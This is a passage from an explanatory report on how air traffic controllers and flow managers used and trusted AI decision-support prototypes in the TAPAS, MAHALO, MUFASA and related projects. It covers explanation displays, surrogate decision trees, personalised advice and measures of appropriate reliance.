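Here *q*(*i*) is a list of *d* numbers computed from flight *i*, and *k*(*i*, *j*) is a list of the same length computed from flight *j* and the geometry between the two flights. The sum runs over flight *i* and every flight *m* joined to it, so the weights, called attention weights, add up to 1. The last layer uses the combined numbers to compute a Q-value for each of 32 actions. An aircraft can go one level up or down, turn 10 or 20 degrees either way, fly 7 knots faster or slower, go direct to one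 of its next four waypoints, or carry on as before. Turns and speed changes last between 30 seconds and three minutes.

In the crossing of A and B, a 20-degree turn works only if A holds it long enough. If A turns right 20 degrees and returns to its old heading after two minutes, it passes B at 4.6 NM, which is too close. If it returns after three minutes, it passes at 6.8 NM.

The calculation leaves out aircraft C, 1,000 feet below B, because only flights in a predicted conflict count as neighbours and C is properly separated from all other aircraft. The network could therefore give a high Q-value to a descent for B without any information about C, whose position rules that descent out. The system can still detect the problem when it predicts the effects of the descent, or at a later update, once B has started down. A human controller would consider C relevant from the beginning.

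The training reward is a sum of penalties. A loss of separation subtracts 5 points, and an alert, meaning a conflict only seconds away, subtracts 10. Vouros and colleagues do not explain why the alert has the larger penalty. Smaller penalties apply to changes of course and speed and to missing the agreed exit point. No term directly rewards ensuring separation as opposed to merely maintaining it.

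Vouros and colleagues built 42 traffic scenarios from a sector near Barcelona, trained their best model on 36 of them and tested it on the other six. It resolved 90 per cent of the conflicts there, taking an average of 2.5 actions per scenario and adding about a third of a nautical mile to the affected flights. But it resolved only 81 per cent in the scenarios it had trained on. A model normally does better on scenarios it has trained on, so the six test scenarios were probably easy, or too few to give a stable figure. An earlier version, trained on 30 scenarios, resolved 67 per cent of the conflicts in the same six.

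### A display without an explanation module

Before building the display, the researchers asked controllers what they needed to see. The controllers wanted to know how the system had assessed the conflict, what each action would lead to, how far the aircraft would stray from its flight plan and exit point, and how the alternatives ranked. Vouros and colleagues added that the display should be brief, because controllers have little or no time to explore detailed explanations in a safety-critical situation. Controllers should decide whether to ask for more detail.

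The prototype therefore had no module to explain how the network reached its choice. Instead, a table listed the aircraft in conflict, their altitudes, when the conflict would start and end, and the separation minimum they would infringe. It also showed whether an earlier resolution had caused the conflict. Red bars indicated severity, a score that combines how much of the required separation remains with how fast the aircraft are closing. A second table ranked the possible clearances for each aircraft, and a map showed the conflict from above and from the side.

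For A and B, this information would answer most of the controller's six questions. It identifies the conflict and lists other clearances with the consequences of each, including extra distance and any new conflicts. A descent for B should appear with a new conflict against C, so the controller could see why B has to stay where it is. The display does not show why a right turn ranks above a left one. It also gives the time until the conflict, five minutes, but the controller has only about two and a half minutes before a 20-degree turn is no longer enough.

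Valle and colleagues say the ranking orders clearances by how likely they are to solve the problem. However, the network's Q-values also reflect detours, speed changes and exit points. If the ranking comes from the Q-values, it is harder to interpret, because a clearance may rank near the top for being safe or for keeping the route short.

When one flight has several conflicts, the system can also show its attention weights as a heat map. This comes closest to a view inside the network, and is similar to the saliency maps Mehmeti and colleagues use to show which inputs most affect a network's output. From a high weight for flight B, the controller could tell that the network took B into account when choosing an action for flight A, but not whether B was the reason for turning right or for not climbing.

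### The flow planner

The second prototype is a planning tool that flow managers, not sector controllers, use on the day before the flights. It identifies hotspots, which are hours when demand exceeds 110 per cent of a sector's capacity. Capacity is the number of aircraft that may enter the sector in an hour. The tool can delay flights on the ground or cap their altitude so that they pass below a crowded sector.

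Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, trained a deep Q-network for this task, the same method used to train a small network to steer one aircraft around a no-fly zone. As in the conflict resolver, every flight is an agent and all flights share one network. The program simulates the day in 10-minute steps, and at each step before take-off a flight adds between 0 and 10 minutes to its delay. A flight outside all hotspots receives a positive reward that shrinks as its delay grows. A flight inside a hotspot receives a penalty that depends on how long it stays there.

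On 8 July 2019, a day with 6,581 flights in Spanish airspace, this method reduced the number of hotspots from 79 to an average of 4.6, with 11.4 minutes of delay per flight. On 5 July, it left 38 of 100 hotspots unresolved. Because delaying one flight can create a hotspot elsewhere and delay another flight, even an expert would struggle to work out why a particular aircraft has to wait.

### Training a tree to imitate the network

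To explain individual delays, Kravaris and colleagues used a surrogate model, a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex one. Theirs consists of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions.

1. Run the finished network through 400 simulated days. For each flight and step, record the inputs and the network's Q-value for each possible delay. Make many of the early choices at random, so that the record includes situations that the network would rarely bring about by itself.
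2. Start a separate tree for each of the 11 options, from no added delay to 10 minutes. At first, each tree is a single leaf that predicts the same Q-value for every case.
3. Send the recorded cases through the trees. Whenever another 200 or so have collected in a leaf, look for a question that would divide them usefully, such as whether the flight's existing delay is at most 3.12 minutes. Split the leaf if a statistical test shows that the improvement is unlikely to be chance.
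4. Correct the prediction in each new leaf by −Σ*g*/(λ + Σ*h*). For each case, *g* is the predicted Q-value minus the network's, and *h* is 1. The correction is therefore close to the average amount by which the old prediction was too low. The constant λ keeps it small when few cases have reached the leaf.
5. For a new situation, obtain a prediction from all 11 trees and take the delay with the highest one. Compare this with the network's own choice.

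To read an explanation, the user follows the path from the top of the tree to the leaf where the flight ends up. Kravaris and colleagues call each condition on the path an argument. The arguments in favour come from the tree for the delay the network chose, and the counterarguments come from the tree for another delay. In one example, a flight that already has one minute of delay takes one more. These are the two paths, from the top down.

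| For one more minute | For no more delay |
|---|---|
| The flight is in 3 hotspots | Its first hotspot is in the first sector it crosses |
| The first hotspot is in period 26 | Its second hotspot is in the second sector |
| The existing delay is 1 minute | The second hotspot is in period 25 |
| The third hotspot is in period 26 | The third hotspot is in period 26 |
| It spends 19 minutes in the first sector | The existing delay is 1 minute |

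Counting periods last an hour and start every 20 minutes, so period 26 begins at about 8:40 a.m. The existing delay and the time of the third hotspot appear on both sides, so they do not distinguish them. Kravaris and colleagues compare the remaining factors and conclude that the extra minute depends on the number of hotspots, the time of the first hotspot and the long stay in the first sector.

They also read the order of the conditions as their order of importance. This is doubtful, because a tree starts with the same question for every flight. Both of their published examples from the tree for no delay begin with the sector of the first hotspot, although the flights are different. The order reflects which questions were most useful for sorting thousands of cases, and a condition near the bottom may have decided the outcome for a particular flight.

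Kravaris and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of decisions in which the trees and the network chose the same delay. It ranged from 89.5 to 98.2 per cent, depending on the day and the training. That is high for such a readable model, but less impressive for two reasons. On 5 July, only 2,074 of 6,676 flights were in a hotspot before the planner intervened, so "no more delay" was probably the right answer in a large share of cases, and a tree could score well by getting those right. Kravaris and colleagues do not report agreement separately for cases in which the network imposed a delay. The measure also compares only the delays chosen, so a tree can agree with the network while relying on an input that the network hardly used.

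The trees are also deep, with up to 28 levels of questions when trained on a single day and up to 35 when trained on four. Each path explains only one step, but delays build up over many. One example flight, IBE3340, accumulated 100 minutes of delay over 23 separate decisions, so a full explanation consists of 23 lists of conditions.

### What the flow managers used

The project tested the flow planner and, several months later, the conflict resolver, for three days each at CRIDA, the research centre in Madrid that coordinated TAPAS. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* lists the participants as controllers from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic provider, trainers and industry representatives. Researchers watched over the participants' shoulders, gave them questionnaires on workload, automation and situational awareness, and discussed each session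 with them afterwards. Valle and colleagues do not report how many people took part in either trial. Kravaris and colleagues analysed the flow trial only qualitatively because of the number of operators, which they do not give either.

The flow managers worked through eight exercises based on busy days in 2019. They explored the detailed explanations with interest while learning the tools, but consulted them much less when they ran a scenario as if it were real. They considered the step-by-step history of a solution useful for training and certification but too much for operations. They wanted instead a summary for each sector, with figures such as the number of flights affected and the delay saved.

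However, the operators did not want only summaries. Valle and colleagues report that operators valued being able to trace a solution to the individual flights behind it, and call this traceability key to transparency. When the planner produced a complex solution for the whole of Spain, the operators used the detailed views more often. Kravaris and colleagues give the example of a flight that was delayed although it was originally in no hotspot, because delays to other flights had created a new one. The user cannot find this reason on the ordinary demand chart, so explanations are most useful in cases like this.

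Traceability also mattered at level 2, where the operator decides whether to apply the planner's proposals. The planner solves many hotspots together, so when operators selected only some of its measures, the result did not always work. An operator responsible for Madrid would need to know which delays depend on each other before removing one. The operators also asked for assurance that the planner did not favour any airline or country, which a list of conditions for one flight cannot provide.

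### What the controllers used

To test the conflict resolver, the researchers chose two sectors of the Madrid control centre, Domingo and Toledo, both above FL 345. The traffic came from three days in the summer of 2019. Controllers worked one sector at a time on SACTA, the platform Spanish controllers use in operations, with a "pseudo-pilot" answering their radio calls. They worked without the planning controller who normally shares an executive controller's work. The resolver had been trained on traffic from the Barcelona sectors, not from Madrid.

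The controllers understood the display quickly and needed little or no help with it. At first it was on a second screen, and they were pleased when the researchers moved it onto the radar display, because they did not want to look away from the traffic. The map of the conflict added little to what the radar already showed. They also did not need most of the columns in the table. They wanted the names of the aircraft, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point, the best solution, and the point at which the aircraft should return to its flight plan.

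They also preferred to see one solution by default, with the option of asking for others. This would shorten the display and keep the alternatives available, and it fits the controllers' wish, recorded before the trial, to see how the options ranked. However, a controller would look at the second solution only after disliking the first or suspecting that something was wrong with it.

Some of the complaints were about the resolver's solutions. Controllers said that it should not send an aircraft above its maximum altitude and should preferably descend an aircraft that was due to descend anyway. Vouros and colleagues had already acknowledged that their model does not account for differences in aircraft performance. An explanation such as "climb A, because B is at the same level" would not have helped if A could not climb any higher, and the controllers could spot these errors without an explanation.

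Controllers tended to accept clearances they disagreed with as long as the clearances solved the conflict. This may be reasonable, since more than one clearance can be safe, but it would be dangerous if a clearance solved the conflict between two aircraft and created another one seven minutes later. Valle and colleagues do not report a level 2 test with deliberately unsound clearances, so the trial does not show how well controllers would have distinguished them from sound ones.

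### Accuracy against explanation

Most of the controllers said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because there was often very little time between the detection of a conflict and the clearance. They relied on their own experience to interpret what they saw. Their answers are good evidence against putting long explanations on a conflict display, and they support EASA's doubts about real-time explanation in urgent situations.

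The evidence for the broader conclusion, that accuracy matters more than explanation, is weaker. The prototype had no module to explain the resolver's choices, so the controllers had to compare it with a version they could only imagine. The flow trial provided explanations, but these were long lists of conditions about single flights, and the operators had hours to decide instead of minutes. Neither trial compared controllers who had a short explanation, such as "right turn passes behind B, left turn is 1.4 minutes slower", with controllers who had none.

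The participants most valued seeing the effect of a solution before deciding on it. This preview is a form of transparency, although Valle and colleagues contrast it with explanation, and a controller can check it against the radar picture. If the display shows that A will pass 9.8 NM behind B and leave the sector south of its agreed exit point, the controller can judge the turn without knowing about Q-values. But the predicted effect is only as accurate as the system's data. If the system has the wrong level for C, the display will also show a descent for B as harmless.

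Accuracy is also an average. A resolver that handles 90 per cent of conflicts correctly is more useful than one that handles 70 per cent, but the controller cannot tell from either figure whether the advice on the screen is correct, and needs information about that particular case. José Manuel Cordero of CRIDA, who coordinated the project, gave CORDIS a more moderate view than the paper's conclusion. He compared the system's solutions to chess moves. Some are self-explanatory and others need a little explanation or a lot, up to a point where the explanation is so complex that users have to trust the logic.

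### Trust in CASA

CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation) is a EUROCONTROL system that assigns take-off delays when a sector is overloaded. The flow managers described it as a black box but said they already trust it because it solves the imbalances. They expected to come to trust the new planner in the same way, through continued use, and considered level 3 feasible for flow planning without much explanation.

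CASA is less opaque than a neural network. Its users may not see the calculation, but the principle is simple. CASA delays flights due to enter a congested sector on a first-come, first-regulated basis. A flow manager who knows this can roughly predict what CASA will do, but could not make the same kind of prediction from knowing that a network maximises its expected reward.

It is also unclear how far CASA's results justify the operators' trust. Kravaris and colleagues counted the hotspots that remained in Spanish airspace after the actual regulations on three days in July 2019. The number went from 100 to 99 on one day, from 79 to 81 on another and from 92 to 74 on the third. They warn against comparing these figures directly with their own planner's. Flow managers leave many hotspots to be resolved on the day, and the average delay of about three minutes per flight was far lower than under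 the planner. CASA may well do what its users need, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the statement that it solves the imbalances. They suggest that people can trust a familiar system for years without checking how much of the problem it removes.

The example is even less reassuring for conflict resolution, where controllers have much less time to notice a mistake. Valle and colleagues point out that trust builds slowly and that one serious failure can destroy it quickly, especially in conflict resolution.

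### Monitoring and taking over

The controllers considered levels 1 and 2 workable as tested, but were divided about level 3. They generally expected a controller who only monitors to gradually lose the skill to take over when the system fails. They therefore wanted a degraded mode, in which the system warns of its own malfunction, and enough training to regain control. Explanations would be of limited help with this problem, because a controller who understands why A is turning right still needs practice to fit the turn into a plan for a dozen other aircraft.

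The researchers simulated malfunctions at level 3. In every run, the controller noticed the problem and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues comment that they expected this from well-trained controllers. They are right to be cautious, because the participants still separated aircraft by hand in their regular jobs and so had lost none of the skill that the controllers were worried about losing.

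The number of runs would matter too, but Valle and colleagues do not report it. If there were ten, controllers who generally miss one malfunction in five would still catch all ten about 11 per cent of the time. They also do not say what kind of malfunction the controllers faced, which is just as important. A system that keeps giving plausible clearances based on the wrong level for C is much harder to catch than one that stops giving clearances.

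Small trials like these are good for finding faults in a display. If several experienced controllers say that a map adds nothing to the radar, or that they need to know when the aircraft should return to its route, a designer can act on that without a large sample. But three days of simulation cannot show how people will behave after months of mostly correct advice. This is a serious gap for the project's conclusions, because the trust that the flow managers expected to develop and the loss of skill that the controllers feared both come from prolonged use. After a year of reliable service, a controller could be more willing to leave traffic to the system and also less able to take over from it.

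### Later work by the same researchers

Researchers from the project continued working on both prototypes. The journal article *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers* (2024) calls the conflict resolver ResoLver and reports that controllers validated its transparency in simulation.

For flow planning, Kontogiannis et al. (2023), in *XDQN*, addressed the main weakness of the surrogate trees, that one model decides and another explains. They replaced part of the deep Q-network with an interpretable model, still trained by imitation, so that the model people read also chooses the action. This removes the disagreements between the earlier trees and the network, which occurred in 2 to 10 per cent of cases. In three scenarios for balancing demand and capacity, XDQN performed about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network. The change does not by itself shorten the explanations,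 which the flow managers had complained were too long.

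## MAHALO: advice that varied in explanation and in fit to the controller

A controller may turn down a sound resolution because they would have solved the conflict differently. In the crossing of aircraft A and B, A passes B at 7.4 NM whether it turns 15 degrees left or right. A controller who prefers to send one aircraft behind the other will still dislike the left turn, which takes A in front of B. MAHALO, a SESAR project that reported its main experiment in 2022, tested two ways of dealing with this. One was to make the advice resemble what the controller would have done, which the researchers call strategic conformance. The other was to show more about what the advice was meant to achieve.

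### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The idea comes from MUFASA, an earlier project by some of the same researchers. They wanted to know whether controllers would accept advice from a program that solved conflicts exactly as the controllers did. Nobody could build such a program, so the researchers recorded the controllers' own solutions and presented them as if a program had produced them.

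In the experiment described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland, a few of them still trainees, first solved conflicts by hand. Each scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times normal speed and had one planned conflict, with all aircraft at the same level. In the fourth week, the controllers came back for 16 more runs with advisories. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's, which also worked but used a different aircraft, type of clearance or direction. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

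Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions but only 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also answered faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average instead of 5.9. Both kinds of advice kept the aircraft apart, so safety does not explain the difference.

Busy traffic raised acceptance by almost the same amount as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0 per cent in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, part of the high acceptance came from controllers checking less, and a designer would be mistaken to take it as a sign of success.

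The controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions (61 of 256), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solve the same right-angle crossing four times among other traffic. How consistent the controllers were depended on how the researchers described the solutions. Seven controllers always sent the aircraft they had picked behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

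A controller may therefore regard "turn A right" and "turn B left" as the same solution, because in both cases the turning aircraft goes behind the other. A program that compared only the aircraft and the direction would count them as opposites. So a replay can match every detail of a controller's last solution without capturing the habit that led to it.

The follow-up also shows that controllers can accept advice without agreeing with it. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, whether the researchers attributed the advice to a colleague or to a computer. In the questionnaire afterwards, two respondents said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. The researchers had told everyone that each advisory would solve the conflict, so it was reasonable to accept almost any of them.

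### The solution space diagram

In MUFASA and MAHALO, controllers could see a solution space diagram, a display from Delft University of Technology. It marks the combinations of heading and speed that would lead a selected aircraft into a conflict. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) explain how to construct it in *Ecological interface design*. The steps for aircraft A are as follows.

1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 NM around B, and draw the two lines from A that just touch it. If A's motion relative to B points between these lines, the two will lose separation. At 56.6 NM, the lines lie 5.1 degrees to either side of the direct line from A to B.
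2. Shift this wedge by B's own velocity. It now marks A's actual velocities instead of its velocities relative to B. The result is a triangle with its tip at B's velocity.
3. Draw two rings around A for its lowest and highest possible speeds, and keep the part of the triangle between them. The direction from the centre stands for heading and the distance from the centre for speed.
4. Repeat this for the other aircraft nearby. Any point between the rings and outside all the triangles is a heading and speed that avoids a conflict.

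On A's present heading, the triangle covers speeds from 402 to 573 knots. To avoid B without turning, A would have to slow down by almost 80 knots or speed up by more than 90, and Westin points out that aircraft at high altitude have little room to change speed. The controller can see the size of these speed changes without calculating anything, and can also see that a 15-degree turn in either direction would put A outside the triangle.

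The diagram is therefore good for showing which other horizontal solutions would work. It does not cover changes of level, so it would not show the descent for B or aircraft C, which rules that descent out. It also shows the limits that traffic imposes but not the program's reasons, so the controller cannot tell from it why the program preferred a 15-degree turn to the right when the same turn to the left looks equally good.

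Westin and colleagues tested two versions with the nine Swedish trainees. One showed the full triangles, and the other showed only the headings blocked at the aircraft's current speed. The trainees reported understanding the reasons for the solutions much better with the triangles, but they accepted the same share of advisories with both versions.

### Three kinds of advice and three displays

MAHALO combined the two lines of work. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers. They excluded two with faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenarios, six times each). Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise software that handled the routine traffic, detected conflicts and advised a new heading for one of the aircraft.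 The advice came from three sources.

For the group advice, the researchers trained a convolutional neural network, which finds patterns in images. It learned to match a picture of the solution space diagram, 128 by 64 pixels, to the solution that controllers had chosen. Each solution was expressed as a range of headings, such as a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees for aircraft A. The Italian version was trained on 720 solutions and the Swedish version on 1,296, which included the Italian ones. The network reproduced what controllers had usually done when the diagram looked similar, and was not designed to meet a goal such as a short detour.

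The researchers had planned to train a separate network for each controller, but there were too few solutions per person for the networks to work adequately. Instead, they looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and used those to write the personal advice. Linköping University, one of the partners, describes this as conventional data analysis. Because people fitted the advice to each controller, the results for personal advice do not show that a learned policy could do the same.

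The optimised advice came from a hand-written geometric method called modified voltage potential and was not tailored to the controllers' habits. The method treats an aircraft much like an electric charge, repelled by other aircraft and attracted by its destination. A Q-learning agent adjusted the method's main settings, the distance to aim for at the closest point and how far ahead to act. It learned to avoid losses of separation while keeping detours small. The MAHALO resolver had an intermediate result that a controller could read, such as "pass at 6.6 NM", whereas TAPAS's network went directly from the traffic situation to a value for each clearance.

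The displays differed in how much they showed about this distance. The simplest drew only a line for the advised heading. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a short text giving the distance at the closest point. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination of three kinds of advice, three displays and two conflicts. The aircraft crossed at 68 degrees in one conflict and 134 degrees in the other.

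Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and instruct the other aircraft instead. After each response the simulation paused, and the controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood it.

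### Fit mattered, but the personal advice did not always fit

The kind of advice had significant effects, but they differed between the two countries and between the two conflicts.

| Simulation | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Advice with the highest agreement | Advice that controllers rated most like their own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° crossing | 6.6 NM | Optimised | Optimised |
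| Italy, 134° crossing | 7.7 NM | No significant difference overall | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° crossing | 10.7 NM | Personal and optimised | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134° crossing | 10.5 NM | Personal and group | Personal and group |

Controllers also differed in how they adjusted the advice. In the Italian 68-degree crossing, they changed the distance at the closest point by an average of 0.54 NM when the advice was optimised and 1.62 NM when it was personal. In the Swedish version of the same crossing, the changes were 2.02 NM for optimised advice and 0.70 NM for personal advice.

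One reason is that the researchers gave the agent different options in the two countries, so "optimised" meant different things. In Italy, the agent advised a small turn of about 15 degrees, early in the scenario. In Sweden, its advice came more than a minute later and left a much wider gap between the aircraft.

The other reason is that the personal advice was not closely matched to each controller. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, and most had varied the aircraft, the direction or the distance. In the Italian 68-degree crossing, controllers found the optimised advice more like their own solution than the personal advice, which the researchers had written from the controllers' own data.

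The results look more consistent if one ignores the labels and uses the controllers' ratings. Wherever there was a clear difference, controllers agreed most with the advice they rated most like their own. This supports the idea that fit matters, but less strongly than it seems to, because controllers gave both ratings in the same pause, and someone who likes a solution may easily believe they would have thought of it themselves. MUFASA is better evidence on this point because its researchers knew which solutions were the controller's own.

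### What more information did

Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. If anything, agreement was lower when the display showed more.

To understand this, Westin and colleagues looked only at the optimised advice and split the controllers in each simulation into two halves, according to whether the distance they usually left was closer to or further from the one the advice aimed for. In the Italian 134-degree crossing, with the diagram and text on display, the typical controller in the closer half did not change the advised distance, while the typical controller in the further half changed it by 2.57 NM. The corresponding changes in Sweden were 1.05 and 3.24 NM. But in the Italian 68-degree crossing, controllers in the further half agreed with the advice more than the others did when they saw only the line. With the text, they agreed less than the others, although this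 second difference was not statistically significant.

Suppose two controllers are advised to turn aircraft A right by 15 degrees. One usually leaves 7 NM between crossing aircraft and the other usually leaves 10. If the display shows only a line on the radar, both might accept the advice. If it adds "passes B at 7.4 NM", the second controller may change the turn to 20 degrees, which gives 9.8 NM. Only one controller then accepts the advice as given, but the second has understood it, compared it with their own judgement and corrected it, which an explanation should make possible.

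This account is plausible but rests on a small sample. The halves consisted of nine controllers in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures, three displays and four simulated conflicts allow 84 comparisons between the halves, of which about four would be significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report eleven significant differences. Most of them point in the same direction, but any single one could be due to chance.

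The experiment also tested a narrow kind of transparency. The text was about how far apart the aircraft would pass, but it did not compare a right turn with a left turn, identify a third aircraft that ruled out an option, or indicate how long the decision could wait. A display that included that information might have a different effect.

### Advice that fits and is wrong

The project turned its results into guidelines. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude that advice which fits the controller brings the greatest benefit even with little transparency. In their view, a system that is "doing the right thing" does not need to be transparent.

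The guidelines use "the right thing" to mean advice that matches the controller's preference, but such advice can be unsafe. A controller may prefer to resolve crossings with a change of level. If the program has the wrong level for C, it could advise a descent for B that matches this preference but sends B towards C. Controllers also spend the least time checking advice that matches their preference. In MUFASA, they took 4.4 seconds on average to accept their own solutions and 5.0 to accept a colleague's. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform.

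Personalisation has another drawback in an operations room. Controllers hand traffic over to each other and need to understand what a colleague was doing. Westin notes that their training partly aims to make working styles more alike, and software that adapted to each person would work against this.

The guidelines advise designers to look for the best solution rather than imitate the controller for its own sake, to take the controller's preferences into account where possible, and to explain why the system's solution is better when the two differ. They also suggest target separation as the preference to adapt to. This would be easy to build into a resolver like MAHALO's. The controller could set a preferred distance, such as 8 NM, and the program would search for the shortest detour that respected it. A second set of guidelines, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*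 (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), also draws on ARTIMATION, a project that tested visual explanations of resolutions. It notes that users rejected some valid solutions only because these did not match the users' own strategy.

Both sets of guidelines recommend letting controllers decide what to see and when. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, have since explored a similar approach in workshops with expert controllers. Their assistant gives short reasons for its proposals, and one workshop topic was how selective these explanations should be.

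### Measuring appropriate reliance

The MAHALO partners told the SESAR Joint Undertaking that an AI system should help its users develop "appropriate and calibrated trust". Controllers' acceptance of advice cannot measure such trust, because a controller with well-calibrated trust would reject some advice. The relevant measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting sound advice and rejecting unsound advice.

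Researchers have not agreed on how to report reliance on advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists several measures from earlier studies. Some count only responses to incorrect advice, some combine responses to correct and incorrect advice in one ratio, and one measures reliance on the AI and reliance on oneself separately. For conflict resolution, reporting two separate figures is safer because accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice have very different consequences.

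Suppose controllers accept 95 per cent of sound advice and 90 per cent of unsound advice with a simple display, but 85 per cent of sound advice and 30 per cent of unsound advice with a new display that adds reasons. These figures are invented, as is the table's assumption that one advisory in ten is unsound.

| Out of 1,000 advisories | Simple display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted, out of 900 | 855 | 765 |
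| Unsound advice accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 30 |
| All advice accepted | 945 | 795 |
| Correct decisions | 865 | 835 |

With the reasons, controllers issue 30 unsound clearances instead of 90. They also make fewer correct decisions, and acceptance drops from 94.5 to 79.5 per cent. Someone who measured only acceptance would conclude that the reasons had done harm.

The controllers have also become better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no judgements, measures these two changes separately. According to this model, controllers who had only become more suspicious, and so accepted just 85 per cent of the sound advice, would still accept about 75 per cent of the unsound advice. A fall to 30 per cent means the reasons helped them see which advice was wrong.

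Whether the new display is worthwhile depends on how often the program gives unsound advice. In the table, controllers reject 90 more sound advisories and catch 60 more unsound ones. If only one advisory in 1,000 were unsound, they would reject about 167 additional sound advisories for every additional unsound one they caught. The display might still be worthwhile, because a controller who rejects sound advice solves the conflict by hand, as controllers do today, whereas an unsound clearance can bring two aircraft within 5 NM of each other. But solving conflicts by hand takes time, which is also a risk in heavy traffic.

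MAHALO included no deliberately unsound advice, so its results can only help with the first row of such a table. When controllers with different spacing preferences changed more of the advice, they may have become more discerning or just harder to please. It is also unclear whether a nudge counts as acceptance or rejection. A better test would also check whether the clearance the controller finally issued was safe.

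### When the advice was wrong

Borst and colleagues did include faulty advice. Their 16 participants were students and staff at Delft, not controllers, but all knew the solution space diagram from earlier experiments or courses. They supervised traffic while the computer occasionally gave advice, which they had 30 seconds to accept or reject before the computer carried it out. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 NM behind its true one. The radar showed the aircraft in the right place, but the diagram and the advice both used the broadcast position. In those runs, three of the four advisories were wrong.

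Such an error can be dangerous, as the crossing of A and B shows. The two aircraft are on course to meet, but if B's broadcast position is 7.5 NM too far back along its track, the program calculates that A will pass in front of B at 5.3 NM. It therefore detects no conflict and gives no advice. The diagram marks the present heading as free and headings from about 1 to 19 degrees to the right as blocked.

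A controller can notice the fault because the triangle no longer points towards B on the radar. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that controllers already make similar checks, comparing one tool with another when in doubt. But Borst and colleagues calculate that an error of this size is not visible in the diagram beyond about 50 NM, and A and B are 57 NM apart.

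Half of the participants had extra help linking the triangles to the aircraft. Pointing at an aircraft lit up its triangle, and clicking on a triangle lit up its aircraft. In the more complex traffic, this group identified the faulty aircraft and correctly described the error significantly more often than the other group. Yet they did not reject significantly more of the faulty advice. Both groups accepted faulty advice quite often, even though they knew position errors could occur.

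This is partly because pressing "accept" did not always mean agreement. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received an advisory, and many used the buttons to gain control of it and then gave their own clearance. "Accept" was also the more conveniently placed button. Other participants noticed a problem but thought the advice was merely inefficient, so they accepted it and adjusted the heading. They had to intervene again later because they had missed the real fault. Borst and colleagues therefore conclude that the accept and reject counts are a poor measure of whether people detected the failures.

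The participants with the extra links also inspected more aircraft in simple traffic when there was a fault, and took longer to respond. Borst and colleagues suggest that the links let them see solutions other than the one advised, which gave them more reasons to disagree with the advice. Something similar happened in MAHALO. Designers therefore face a dilemma, because a display that helps people judge advice will also show them alternatives they prefer, even when the advice is sound.

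*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes an experiment with pilots, who also have to judge advice under pressure. In one scenario, the system did not account for Hanover airport being too busy to accept the flight. Pilots who received recommendations were about six times as likely to choose Hanover without considering the traffic as pilots who had no AI support. The sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Like aircraft C in the crossing, the traffic at Hanover was outside the system's calculation and made an otherwise reasonable solution unworkable.

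Professional controllers might do better than Delft students, since they have years of practice doubting their tools. Every controller noticed the problem in the TAPAS malfunction runs, which is weak evidence of this. A convincing experiment would give working controllers plausible but unsound advice, with and without reasons, and record the clearances they issued as well as the buttons they pressed.

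The unsound advice would also have to be rare. Most of the advice in the fault runs at Delft was wrong, which no air traffic provider would tolerate in operation. At realistic error rates, however, an experiment of a few hours would contain hardly any errors to study. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills as a standard test for organisations to monitor whether their staff rely too much on AI. An air traffic provider could collect the evidence slowly by hiding one unsound advisory in each controller's yearly simulator training. With 100 controllers and a true acceptance rate of 30 per cent for unsound advisories, one year of drills would estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points.

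## ARTIMATION: a bare solution against two kinds of explanation

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, showed controllers computed solutions with and without an explanation. In a 2022 test at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, all 11 experienced controllers preferred the display without an explanation. The researchers had expected the explanations to help. In CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, Shahina Begum of Mälardalen University, which hosted the project, describes the approach as making AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable".

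### A search, not a learned policy

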